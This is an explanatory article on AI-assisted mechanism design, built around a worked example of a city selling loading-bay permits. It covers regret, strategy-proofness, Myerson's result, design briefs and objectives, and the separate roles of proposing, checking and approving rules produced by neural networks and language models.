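# AI-assisted mechanism design with human approval of proposed rules

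## What a mechanism is, and who proposes, checks and approves its rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with the result a seller, a hospital or a government wants and looks for rules that will produce it even when everyone involved pursues their own advantage. Economists usually work in the other direction, taking the rules of a market or an election as given and asking how people will behave under them. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 2007 award in economics, Leonid Hurwicz initiated the theory, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it, and economists have since used it to identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) adds to these uses the clearing houses that match organs with patients and applicants with schools.

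Theorists long did this work with pencil and paper, but AI systems can now do part of it. A neural network or a language model generates *candidate rules* (proposed rule sets that nobody has yet approved) for an auction, a tax or a public budget. Other software tests them, and people decide whether any should come into force. How far people can rely on such proposals depends on a few precise ideas about incentives, most of which predate the AI systems.

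### Two loading-bay permits

A *mechanism*, or rule set, turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. A *participant* is a person or firm that acts under the rules, possibly strategically.

Suppose a city is selling two loading-bay permits, and four firms want one each. The firms value a permit at 10, 6, 5 and 3. A mechanism for this sale consists of an allocation rule, which determines who gets a permit based on the bids, and a payment rule, which determines who pays what.

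Each of the four numbers is a *private value*, known only to the firm that holds it. If the city knew the values, it could give the permits to the firms that value them at 10 and 6 and set a price. Instead, it has to rely on what the firms report, and they will choose their reports based on what they stand to get. Whether they overstate or understate their values depends on the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that buyers have reason to overstate what an item is worth to them if the highest bidder wins at a price the seller has set in advance, and to understate it if the winner pays its own bid.

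Suppose the city takes sealed bids, gives the permits to the two highest bidders and charges each winner its own bid. If all four firms bid their true values, the firms that value a permit at 10 and 6 win, and the city collects 16. Neither winner gains anything, since each pays what the permit is worth to it. Either winner could have bid just above 5 and still won, saving almost 5 for the firm that bid 10 and almost 1 for the firm that bid 6. The two losers could not have done better, because either would have had to bid more than 6 to win a permit it values at 5 or 3.

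These missed savings are the firms' regrets. *Regret* is the most that a participant could gain by misreporting, given the others' reports:

regretᵢ = max over b of [ uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(vᵢ) ]

Here vᵢ is firm i's true value, and b ranges over every bid the firm could make. The firm's gain, uᵢ, is the value of what it receives minus what it pays, with the other firms' bids held fixed. (The saving is "almost" 5 because the firm whose value is 10 can get as close to 5 as it likes but can't reach it.) *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) models an auction as a neural network. It averages the quantity defined above over many draws of the bidders' values and trains the network to earn revenue while holding that average at zero.

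A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Regret is then zero for every set of values, so finding zero regret for one set does not show that a rule is strategy-proof. If all four firms happened to value a permit at 5, for example, the pay-your-bid rule would show no regret, since any winner who bid less would lose the permit. The rule could still be manipulated at other values.

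If the city keeps the same allocation rule but charges both winners the highest losing bid, which is 5, revenue is 10. The firm that values a permit at 10 gains 5, and the firm that values one at 6 gains 1. Neither can gain more by changing its bid, because the price stays at 5 unless the bid drops below 5, and then the firm loses a permit it wanted at that price. The firm that values a permit at 5 could win by bidding above 6, but the highest losing bid would then be 6, so it would pay more than the permit is worth to it. The firm that values a permit at 3 would lose even more by doing the same.

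| Value of a permit to the firm | Payment if winners pay their own bids | Regret | Payment if winners pay the highest losing bid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | almost 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | almost 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City's revenue from truthful bids | 16 | | 10 | |

The revenue of 16 in the bottom row assumes truthful bids, but the first rule rewards untruthful ones. A council member who saw only that row would choose the first rule and might not get the 16. If both winners bid just above 5, revenue is little more than 10. Firms may also misjudge the competition. If the firm that values the permit at 6 expects weak competition and bids 4.5, it loses to an honest bid of 5, and the permit goes to a firm that values it less.

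Most designers add a second requirement, *voluntary participation* (individual rationality in the technical literature), which means that no participant who reports truthfully ends up worse off than by staying away. The highest-losing-bid rule meets this requirement because winners pay no more than they bid and losers pay nothing. An entry fee of 2 would violate it, because the firms that value a permit at 5 and 3 would each pay 2 and get no permit.

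A *VCG payment*, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, also gives a price of 5. It charges each participant the loss that its presence causes the others. When the firm that values a permit at 10 takes part, the other three firms get a total value of 6. Without it, the firms with values of 6 and 5 would win the permits and get 11, so it pays the difference of 5. For the firm with a value of 6, the others get 10 with it and 15 without it, so it also pays 5. The two losers displace nobody and pay nothing. VCG payments equal the highest losing bid here because each firm wants one permit and bids for itself. The two could differ if a single owner controlled two of the firms.

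### Myerson's result

*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) considers a seller with a single object who is unsure what the possible buyers would pay for it. One part of the theory has become the main tool for building and testing auction rules by computer. It concerns *monotone* allocation rules, under which a winner who raises its bid still wins if the other bids stay the same. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) states the result in a form that a program can use. An allocation rule can be part of a strategy-proof auction if and only if it is monotone, and the allocation rule then determines the payments. A winner pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won, and losers pay nothing. The lecture notes *Myerson's Lemma (cont'd) and Revenue Optimization* (Cai, 2014) make explicit the convention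 that losers' payments rest on, that a bid of zero costs zero. They also note that the result holds wherever a single number describes each participant's value, so it covers the loading bays as well as the sale of a single object.

If the other firms' bids are fixed and two winning bids would carry different prices, a firm would always submit the one with the lower price. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give each firm a single price for winning, given the others' bids. The firm should then win whenever its value is above that price and lose whenever it is below. This makes the allocation monotone and sets the price at the bid where the firm goes from losing to winning, which is 5 for both winners in the loading-bay sale. No other payment is compatible with truthful bidding under this allocation, so we can conclude that the pay-your-bid rule is open to manipulation without testing any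 bids.

A rule that fails the test shows why monotonicity is necessary. A council that dislikes favouring the richest firm might award the permits to the second- and third-highest bidders. If all firms bid truthfully, the firms that value a permit at 6 and 5 win. The firm that values a permit at 10 can win one by bidding 5.5 instead. No payment rule can prevent this, because the firm that values a permit at 10 would also pay any price that a firm valuing it at 5.5 would accept.

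Nothing as simple exists when participants want different bundles of items. Dütting and colleagues observe that after 30 to 40 years of intense research, the revenue-maximising auction had still not been fully worked out for two bidders and two items. Even in the simpler setting, familiar rules can raise less revenue than is possible. In one set of simulations, Guo and colleagues sold two items to three, four or five bidders who each wanted one and whose values were correlated, so that one bidder's value carried information about another's. Their benchmark was the highest-losing-bid rule with the best possible *reserve price*, a minimum that any winner must pay. Its revenue fell on average 5.1 percent short of a theoretical ceiling, while the auctions they derived with a small neural network fell 0.67 percent short and were still strategy-proof. The values came from randomly generated distributions,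 so the results show that revenue can be improved, but not how much a real city would gain.

### How the search for rules became a computation

The *revelation principle* narrows the search for the best mechanism, which would otherwise cover every kind of bidding round, deadline and form. Whatever outcomes participants reach by playing strategically under one set of rules, another set can reach by asking them for their private values and making honesty their best answer. The second set adds a layer to the first that takes each participant's honest report and plays the best strategy on that participant's behalf.

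*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2014), first presented in 2002, gives this construction. The Nobel Prize's popular account of its 2007 award traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. It says researchers first find the best rule that asks participants for their values, which is often straightforward to do, and then translate that rule back into something more like a real institution.

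Conitzer and Sandholm proposed using a computer to design a new mechanism for each problem. Earlier theorists had looked for general mechanisms that would work for any group of participants, but had run into impossibility theorems and assumptions that many settings do not meet, such as the freedom to use payments. Conitzer and Sandholm's program receives the list of participants, the preferences each might have, the probability of each preference and an objective, and it returns the best rule that nobody can manipulate. A rule that has to work for only one case can sometimes achieve what an impossibility theorem rules out for general mechanisms. However, the program must solve each problem anew, and the paper's main results are about how hard that is. For rules that use neither chance nor payments, the problem is NP-complete, even with two participants. In practice, this means that no known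 method stays fast as the problem grows, although a finished answer is quick to check. If the rule may use lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently as long as the number of participants is small.

*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) dates the field of automated mechanism design from that earlier paper and names two weaknesses of the original approach. It scales badly, and its answer can be a huge table of numbers from which people learn little. The linear program took 69 hours when Dütting and colleagues ran it for two bidders and three items, even with each value rounded to one of five levels. Neural networks reduced the scaling problem, but their rules were still hard to interpret. Newer methods aim to fix that too by having language models write the rules as readable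 program code.

### Three jobs, and why they stay apart

Putting an AI system's rule into force involves three roles. The *proposer* is the AI system that generates candidate rules, together with the people who run it. It works from a *design brief*, a written statement of the objective, the hard constraints and what the proposer may change. The *checker* is the person or program that tests whether a candidate rule has the properties the proposer claims. The *approver* is the person, body or electorate whose consent puts a rule into force. Without that consent, the rules already in force, called the *status quo*, continue. For the loading bays, the proposer might be software that the transport office runs, the checker a separate program or an outside economist, and the approver the city council.

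One reason to separate proposing rules from checking them is that, by the complexity result above, finding a good rule is hard, while testing a given one is much easier. Suppose the four firms may bid only whole numbers from 0 to 10, which gives 14,641 possible combinations of bids. To test a rule for strategy-proofness by brute force, a program compares each firm's truthful bid with its ten alternatives in every combination. That makes 585,640 comparisons, which take an ordinary computer moments. But there are six ways to give two permits to four firms, so there are 6 to the power of 14,641 possible allocation rules that always sell both, a number with more than 11,000 digits. The council therefore does not need to understand or trust how a proposer found its rule, as long as someone can test the rule itself. This advantage shrinks as the number of firms grows. With twenty firms bidding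 the same whole numbers, there would be more than 600 billion billion combinations, and the checker would need a proof or a more efficient search instead of brute force.

The proposer's own figures are also the most likely to make the proposal look better than it is. A system that designs auctions by driving down regret has to search for the most profitable lie, and it may not find it. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that when the search misses the best misreport, the estimate can be substantially lower than the actual regret. In the loading-bay sale, suppose a tester of the pay-your-bid rule tried only bids of 9 and 4 for the firm that values its permit at 10. The bid of 9 would save the firm 1 and the bid of 4 would lose it the permit, so the tester would report a regret of 1 when the true figure is almost 5. Errors of this kind also affect revenue figures.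 Guo and colleagues argue that the revenue of RegretNet, the neural-network method of Dütting and colleagues, looks higher than it should because its auctions are only approximately strategy-proof. When they forced a version of it to be exactly strategy-proof, auctions designed by hand sometimes beat it.

Research groups already separate the proposer from the checker in their software. In the system of Liu and colleagues, a language model writes only the allocation rule, as a short piece of code. The researchers' own code, which the model cannot alter, then makes the allocation monotone, calculates the payments from Myerson's result and scores the auction on simulated bids. Guo and colleagues train a network to imitate a high-revenue allocation, then run a separate optimisation program that searches for any winner who would lose by bidding more. If the program finds one, they add the example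 to the training data, and a final repair step can raise the winner's price until the fault is gone. The proposer and checker exchange information here, but this seems harmless because the final test covers every possible bid, so a network cannot pass just by learning the examples. A checker that relied on a fixed sample of bids would be much less useful if the proposer had access to the sample.

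The checker can be a conventional computer program. In *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018) present a *formal proof*, one that a computer program has checked step by step, of Vickrey's theorem on the second-price auction. That auction is the loading-bay rule with only one permit for sale. They note that a computer does not get tired or defer to authority, makes no hidden assumptions, and can easily repeat the work. The proof's guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the mathematical model, so a proof that assumes four independent firms gives the city no assurance if one of the four is a subsidiary of another.

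Separation also has a drawback, since the proposer must keep to rules that the checker can handle. The exact test that Guo and colleagues use works only on very small networks, and a larger network might conceivably earn more. For a public body, this limit seems worth accepting, because otherwise nobody outside the proposer's team could confirm the main advantage claimed for the rule.

Approval is a separate step for a different reason. A checker can establish that a rule is strategy-proof, but many rules are, and they treat people differently. At the firms' true values, the highest-losing-bid rule raises 10 and gives the permits to firms that value them at 16 in total. Adding a reserve price of 5.5 raises revenue to 11 with the same winners, while a reserve of 7 leaves one permit unsold and brings in 7. A free lottery raises nothing and produces an average total value of 12, but it gives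 the firm that values a permit at 3 the same chance as the firm that values it at 10. All four rules are strategy-proof, including the lottery, where firms can't gain by lying because they submit no bids. To choose among them, the city must weigh its budget against the use of the kerb and the claims of small firms, and it must do so before it sees any bids.

No amount of computing settles that choice, and Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that designers can make much of it without noticing. When researchers train a system on people's votes, someone has already decided whom to ask and how to combine their answers, and a simple majority rule can override a legitimate minority. They also argue that social policies gain legitimacy from transparency, which large neural networks mostly lack. They concluded that AI-designed mechanisms were not ready for real-world deployment, especially in matters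 such as wealth redistribution and public health. The article was reviewed in 2024, and the proposers have improved since. But the later evidence from auctions is still indirect. In 2026, Guo and colleagues tested their auctions on distributions built from recorded bids in real markets, so no bidder had to respond to the new rules.

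## Deciding what the rules should achieve and what the AI may change

Before software can search for a good permit sale, the city must decide what would make one good. The city does this in the design brief by setting an *objective*, *constraints* that no score can override, and a closed list of *levers* (the parts of the rules that the proposer may change).

### Writing the brief

Suppose the city sells its two loading-bay permits twice a year. In the busy season the four firms value a permit at 10, 6, 5 and 3, as before. In the quiet season they value one at 8, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order. The first two firms are large, and the last two are small and local. The transport office is comparing three strategy-proof rules. Under the plain rule, the two highest bidders win and pay the highest losing bid. The reserve rule adds a minimum price of 6. Under the set-aside rule, the city auctions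 one permit among the large firms and the other among the small firms, and each winner pays the losing bid in its group.

| Rule | Revenue over the year | Value of the permits to the winners | Permits to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14 | 27 | 0 |
| Reserve of 6 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Set-aside | 13 | 25 | 2 |

Each rule ranks first in one column. An instruction to design "a fair and efficient sale" would be useless to the proposer because all three rules arguably fit it. The brief has to name a quantity that a program can calculate.

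The reserve rule earns the most, but it leaves one permit unsold in the quiet season, when only one firm values a permit at 6 or more. A council that dislikes empty bays might deduct 1 from a rule's score for every unsold permit. The reserve rule would then score 17 and still win, because a single reserve price that always sells both permits can raise at most 16, with a reserve of 3. If the council instead makes "both permits must sell" a constraint, it rules out the reserve of 6 however much that reserve earns. The council also learns that the constraint lowers revenue by 2 a year, from 18 to 16.

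Kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, are a higher-stakes example. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) designed a method that first maximises the number of transplants and uses judgments about which patients deserve priority only to choose among plans that reach that maximum. The method therefore selects a plan with three transplants over a plan with two, no matter how strongly people favour the patients in the smaller plan.

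The list of levers also affects the result. The transport office has so far allowed either a single reserve price or a set-aside. If the proposer could combine the set-aside with a separate reserve for each group, it could set reserves of 8 for large firms and 2 for small firms. Revenue would rise to 21, the winners would hold permits worth 25 to them, and small firms would get two permits. That beats the reserve of 6 in all three columns. The council may still want to forbid it, because large firms would pay more for the same stretch of kerb and would have a reason to set up small subsidiaries. A short list of levers makes rules easier to check and defend, as with the hospital rules under "Finding unintended incentives", but it can exclude better rules as well as worse ones.

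### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to income tax in a simulated economy. Its planner, a neural network, could set only the tax rates for seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. It could not move the bracket boundaries or tax two people with the same income differently, and the government always shared the revenue equally among the workers.

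One of the two objectives they tried multiplies equality by productivity:

score = equality × productivity

equality = 1 − [N / (N − 1)] × Gini

N is the number of workers, productivity is the sum of their incomes, and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that equals zero when everyone has the same amount. If four workers earn and hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the Gini index is 0.25, equality is two-thirds and the score is about 67. If each has 20 coins instead, the economy produces a fifth less but scores 80. In this example, moving to perfect equality would raise the score even if output fell by almost a third. A government that adopted the formula would be accepting that exchange, which it might or might not want.

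The workers in the simulation were also neural networks. They moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses, earning 10 to 30 coins for each depending on their skill. Their reward rose with their money after tax and fell with the labour they did. Workers and planner both learned by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error guided by a numerical reward. This makes the problem two-level, because changing the tax rates changes which behaviour earns the workers the most reward, and their new behaviour changes which rates are best.

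Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, so Zheng and colleagues staggered it. The workers first trained for 50 million steps without taxes. They then faced almost random tax rates, which taught them to respond to many different schedules. The planner began to optimise only later. When it started too early, it failed to improve, partly because it was learning from workers who could not yet respond sensibly.

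The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001 for the best tax rate at each income level:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the government places on people who earn more than that amount, relative to the average person. a measures how quickly incomes thin out above that level, and e, the *elasticity*, measures how strongly income responds to the share of it that people keep. With G at 0.5, a at 2 and e at 0.25, the best rate is 50 percent. If people respond four times as strongly, it falls to 20 percent. Economists can estimate a and e from data, but the government has to choose G by deciding how much different people's gains matter.

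In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the AI planner and the formula produced nearly the same taxes. In the trading economy with four workers, Zheng and colleagues report that the planner scored 12 percent higher than the formula on equality times productivity, and 8 percent higher on an average of the workers' wellbeing that gives more weight to those with less money. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent, respectively. The comparison was reasonably favorable to the formula, since the researchers tried many elasticities and kept the one that worked best. The formula's weakness was that it treats each person's response as independent. When the rate in the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers, who sold these materials, lost income.

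The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. The planner set high rates for middle incomes and lower rates on either side, so high earners shifted work between years to earn their income in bursts. In an invented example, the rate is 10 percent up to 40 coins, 60 percent from 40 to 160 and 10 percent above that. A worker who earns 120 coins in each of two years pays 104 in tax, while one who earns 40 in the first year and 200 in the second pays 84. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and bunching income doesn't lower the tax. Their planner still scored higher, but it faced only the kinds of avoidance that the simulation allowed. Workers could not hide income, for instance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the welfare ranking depends on the chosen objective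 and on people responding only in the ways modelled.

Zheng and colleagues did not consider their tax schedules ready for real use and could not explain them intuitively. Later researchers replaced the neural networks with language models, which can give reasons in words. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with incomes and occupations based on US census data, and let the planner change each bracket's rate by at most 20 percentage points at a time. The planner's best schedule raised the study's measure of welfare by 93 percent over current US rates. A tuned Saez-style schedule raised it by 114 percent, although the researchers found that schedule by searching outwards from the planner's own. *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, reports that a language-model planner outperformed the Saez formula.

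These results don't settle whether AI planners beat the formula. Each group simulated its own workers and chose its own measure of success, so the percentages are not comparable. The measure used by Karten and colleagues also divides each worker's wellbeing by income, which makes someone on $20,000 count five times as much as someone on $100,000, so a 93 percent gain on it does not mean that living standards rose by 93 percent. Their planner ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters. Current models might do better, but someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each worker's wellbeing.

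### Who chooses the objective

In the AI Economist, the researchers chose the objective, much as officials would in a government. This is quick and leaves someone answerable for the choice, but it can go badly. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the priorities in kidney exchanges ad hoc, and outsiders find it hard to see how they do it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) cites a program that Boston commissioned to schedule school start times. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped it after protests.

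A second approach is to let participants vote on the aim. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call their version Social Environment Design. Participants first report their preferences over a list of possible objectives, such as the highest total welfare or the best outcome for the worst-off person. A voting rule turns these reports into one objective, and an AI planner designs rules to maximise it. The participants live under those rules for a while, and then they vote again. The brief can also set a hard limit on how far the new rules may depart from the starting ones. (Other researchers train the AI on votes over the rules themselves, which comes up under "Testing rules with the people who will live under them".)

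The result of a vote on the rules depends heavily on who gets to vote. In the loading-bay sale, the firm with the highest values gains 11 a year under the plain rule, 9 under the set-aside and 6 under the reserve rule. The other large firm gains only under the plain rule, one small firm gains only under the set-aside, and the last firm never wins a permit. None of the four has any reason to vote for revenue, though residents would benefit from what the city spends it on. Zhang and colleagues allow for such interests by letting the policy-maker's preferences count in the vote.

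A majority may also choose rules that harm the minority. Karten and colleagues let simulated workers elect their tax planner, and in a society of three, two workers kept electing each other while the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. Zhang and colleagues hope that a vote on aims, with a better voting rule than simple majority, could protect minorities, but they leave this problem open, along with how to stop people from misreporting their preferences. The case for voting on aims still rests mostly on argument, because their paper illustrates it with an apple-picking game with taxes and gives no experimental results.

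Lee and colleagues went further in practice, spending a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations that can use it. Staff matched donations by hand, often based on convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to the neediest places could mean longer drives for volunteers. The researchers recruited 23 people from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, and asked them to choose between pairs of possible deliveries that differed in distance, poverty rate and similar factors. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whether that rule or the estimated model represented them better.

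For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a *Borda count*. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If three of five models rank A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank B first, C second and A last, B wins by 7 points to A's 6. Most of the models rank A first, but none ranks B last. On past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without increasing travel distances. But the people who eat the food did not take part, and only 15 of the participants completed all the individual sessions.

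Freedman and colleagues collected their kidney-exchange weights from online workers, as a proof of concept. They asked 100 people which patient characteristics a policy should and should not consider, and kept the three that most people thought it should: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients. They chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94 percent of the comparisons that included this patient. The researchers stress that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policy-makers and patients.

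For a public body, it seems sensible for officials to write the constraints and the list of levers, which depend on law and budgets, and for the people affected to supply the weights. Elicited weights are most useful where people know the trade-off first-hand, as the food volunteers did. Officials still have to represent anyone who does not take part.

### When people don't yet know what they want

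People often can't state their aims in advance, although everything above assumes they can. A council member may support "access for small firms" until a table shows that it reduces revenue by 5. Lee and colleagues note that even people who agree on a principle tend to disagree about the thresholds and trade-offs that an algorithm needs. Their participants formed their views by working through cases, and the way the researchers asked may have influenced the answers, so a brief may record opinions that its own questionnaire helped to create.

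The usual reply is that a brief doesn't have to be right the first time. Zhang and colleagues build a new vote into every round, and Lee and colleagues let participants move back and forth between judging cases and writing rules. Such revision answers much of the objection, since people can correct an aim once they see what it leads to. But *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can tire people out. Officials who have seen the candidates might also rewrite the aim to suit the one they already like. The city can limit this risk by keeping the brief unchanged within each round and publishing the reason for every change between rounds.

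### Signs of a bad brief

If reviewers keep disliking the candidates that score highest, the brief has probably left something out. Suppose the council rejects the proposal with separate reserves of 8 and 2 because it objects to charging firms different minimum prices. Rejecting that one candidate won't help much, since the proposer may next suggest 7.9 and 2. The council should add equal minimum prices as a constraint and run the search again. If reviewers can't give a reason that applies beyond the candidate they're reviewing, they may be reacting to an unfamiliar rule, and the brief could be fine.

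Another sign is that a small change in the weights changes which rule wins. Say the transport office scores each rule in the table by its revenue plus a bonus for every permit that goes to a small firm. With a bonus of 2.4, the reserve rule beats the set-aside by 18 to 17.8, but with a bonus of 2.6, the set-aside wins by 18.2 to 18. Hardly anyone could say whether a small firm's permit is worth 2.4 or 2.6, yet small firms get two permits a year under one value and none under the other. The office can find such cases by rerunning the search with slightly different weights. If the winner changes, the office should show the council both rules and let the council choose.

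Some sets of weights are less fragile. In simulations of the kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues found that the exact numbers mattered little as long as the order of priority among patients stayed the same. The order mattered a good deal to patients whose blood types made them hard to match, so a review of the brief should concentrate on the order.

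## Generating candidate rules

Once the city has written its brief, the proposer can search for rules that score well under it. Researchers use three main methods. A *linear program* fills in a table with an outcome for every combination of reports, a neural network learns a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, and a language model writes a few lines of code. The form of the rule affects what a checker can prove about it and whether a council member can read it.

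### Filling in a table

Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program treats every entry in the table as an unknown. For each combination of reports r, which occurs with a known probability Pr(r), it has to find x(o, r), the probability of each outcome o, and pᵢ(r), the payment of each participant i. If the objective is revenue, the program is:

maximise Σᵣ Pr(r) × Σᵢ pᵢ(r)

honesty: Σₒ x(o, r) × vᵢ(o) − pᵢ(r) ≥ Σₒ x(o, r′) × vᵢ(o) − pᵢ(r′)

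participation: Σₒ x(o, r) × vᵢ(o) − pᵢ(r) ≥ 0

Here vᵢ(o) is what outcome o is worth to participant i if i's report in r is true. The honesty constraint must hold for every participant, every r and every r′ that differs from r only in that participant's report. The probabilities for each combination must be non-negative and sum to 1. The program is linear because it only adds the unknowns or multiplies them by known numbers.

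Suppose a single firm wants a permit and values it at 4 or 10 with equal probability. Charging the firm whatever it reports would raise 7 on average if it were honest, but a firm with a value of 10 would report 4. Let q be the probability that a firm reporting 4 gets the permit. The participation constraint caps that firm's payment at 4q. A firm with a value of 10 could then gain 6q by reporting 4. The honesty constraint requires that it gain at least as much by reporting 10, so it pays at most 10 − 6q. Average revenue is 5 − q, so the program sets q to zero and sells only at a price of 10. If the lower value were 6 instead of 4, revenue would be 5 + q, and the best rule would always sell at 6.

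The problem is that the table grows quickly. With n participants and T possible values each, it covers Tⁿ combinations, and the program needs n × Tⁿ × (T − 1) honesty constraints. Four firms bidding whole numbers from 0 to 10 require 585,640 constraints, which are the same comparisons a brute-force checker would make. There are 11 ways to hand out up to two permits, so the program must also find 161,051 probabilities and 58,564 payments. Adding a fifth firm raises the number of honesty constraints to about 8 million, while allowing half-unit bids from four firms raises it to about 15.6 million. The 69-hour run that Dütting and colleagues reported involved only two bidders, but each had 125 possible combinations of values, with five levels for each of three items, which gives almost 3.9 million honesty constraints.

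The guarantee also covers only the values in the table. Participants whose true values fall between entries may gain by choosing how to round them.

### Training a neural network

RegretNet, the system of Dütting and colleagues, accepts any bid and doesn't use a table. One network turns the bids into probabilities of winning. The other charges each bidder a fraction of what its bid implies the result is worth to it, so an honest bidder never pays more than its value. The design doesn't guarantee honest bids, so the program has to train the networks to encourage them. For a sample of values, it looks for each bidder's most profitable false bid, adjusts both networks to reduce the quantity below, and repeats.

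loss = −revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ × regretᵢ + (ρ / 2) × Σᵢ regretᵢ²

Revenue and regret are averages over the sample. λᵢ is a penalty on bidder i's regret. The program raises this penalty as long as regret remains, and ρ determines how fast it rises. The loading-bay sale shows why the penalty has to rise. With truthful bids, the pay-your-bid rule has revenue of 16 and total regret of almost 6, while the highest-losing-bid rule has revenue of 10 and no regret. Without the squared term, the pay-your-bid rule scores about 13 and wins if λ is 0.5 for every firm, but scores about 4 and loses if λ is 2.

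A penalty can make violations rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Liu and colleagues trained a similar network to refund auction payments to the bidders and penalised it for refunding more than the auction had collected. After 200,000 rounds of training, it still refunded too much in 3.5 percent of 3,000 test cases. Regret can also remain after training, and measuring it is a task for the checker (see "Checking that a rule has the properties claimed for it").

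GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes presented in 2024, eliminates regret by having the network generate a menu of priced options for each bidder, using only the other bidders' bids. Every menu includes the option to receive nothing and pay nothing. The auction then gives each bidder the option that is best for it according to its own bid. A bidder can't alter its own menu, and an honest bid already gets it the best option there, so lying can't get it a better one. This holds for any menus the network might generate, even before training.

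The highest-losing-bid rule works this way. The firm that values a permit at 10 faces rival bids of 6, 5 and 3, and its menu offers a permit for 5 or nothing for 0. The firm that values one at 5 faces bids of 10, 6 and 3, so its menu offers a permit for 6 and the firm chooses nothing. Exactly two firms buy. If the network instead offered everyone a permit for 4, three firms would choose one, but the city has only two. GemNet therefore trains its network to avoid such clashes. After training, it adjusts the prices on a grid of possible bids, with enough margin that choices can't clash between grid points either. This adjustment is itself a large computation. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, lists menu architectures among the main results of automated design.

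Both systems require designers to write down what participants want. When designers can't, a program can try to learn how people respond to rules. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that infers hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, from participants' past behaviour and predicts how they would react to a new rule. A second network is trained to choose rules inside the simulator, which reduces the number of trials on the participants themselves. The researchers report better results than other reinforcement-learning methods on tax, team coordination and facility location. However, the participants in their tests were also simulated, and the method does not guarantee strategy-proofness.

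A GemNet menu for one set of bids is easy to understand, but the network that generates the menus isn't. Researchers have started to study how trained auction networks work, as in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), but a council that wants a rule it can print in a by-law will probably prefer code.

### Having a language model write the rule

A language model can write readable code, but it may write a rule that rewards lying, so Liu and colleagues repair the rules it produces.

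For the sale of a single item, the researchers leave the allocation function blank, so the starting version does nothing. The function is meant to take the bids and return a score for each bidder and one for keeping the item. The highest score determines who gets the item.

To make the allocation monotone, the repair takes the bidder the function chose, holds the other bids fixed and lowers a trial bid for that bidder from the maximum of 1 in steps of 0.00001. The first trial bid that no longer wins becomes the price. If the bidder's actual bid is above the price, the bidder gets the item and pays the price. Otherwise the item stays unsold.

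Suppose a function gives the item to anyone who bids between 0.3 and 0.5, or above 0.7. A bid of 0.45 wins but a bid of 0.6 loses, so the function isn't monotone. The repair sets the price at 0.7, which is more than the 0.45 bid, so the seller earns nothing. The repaired rule is strategy-proof however strange the original function was, except for irregularities narrower than the step.

The researchers' fixed code then calculates the average revenue over 10,000 simulated sets of bids. Because scoring comes after the repair, functions that need heavy repair tend to score badly, and the search moves towards functions that need little.

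The search uses FunSearch, an existing program that evolves code with a language model. In each round, FunSearch picks some earlier functions from a database and gives them to the model with a description of the task. It may add an instruction, such as writing something totally different or changing the key parameters. The model returns a new function, which the fixed code repairs, scores and stores. In the experiments, the database held ten separate populations of functions, and the program restarted the weaker ones every hour to keep the search from settling too early on one idea.

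In a second version, the researchers first train a neural network and then score each function by how closely its output matches the network's. This produces a readable approximation of the network's rule, which people can't read directly.

### What the repaired code achieved

The first test was whether the system could rediscover Myerson's revenue-maximising auction for two bidders with independent values. Myerson's rule converts each bidder's value v into a *virtual valuation*:

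virtual valuation = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

A bidder with value v has a virtual valuation of v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v and f(v) is the density of values at v. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation, or to nobody if all are negative. For values spread evenly between 0 and 10, the virtual valuation is 2v − 10, so the seller should refuse any bid below 5.

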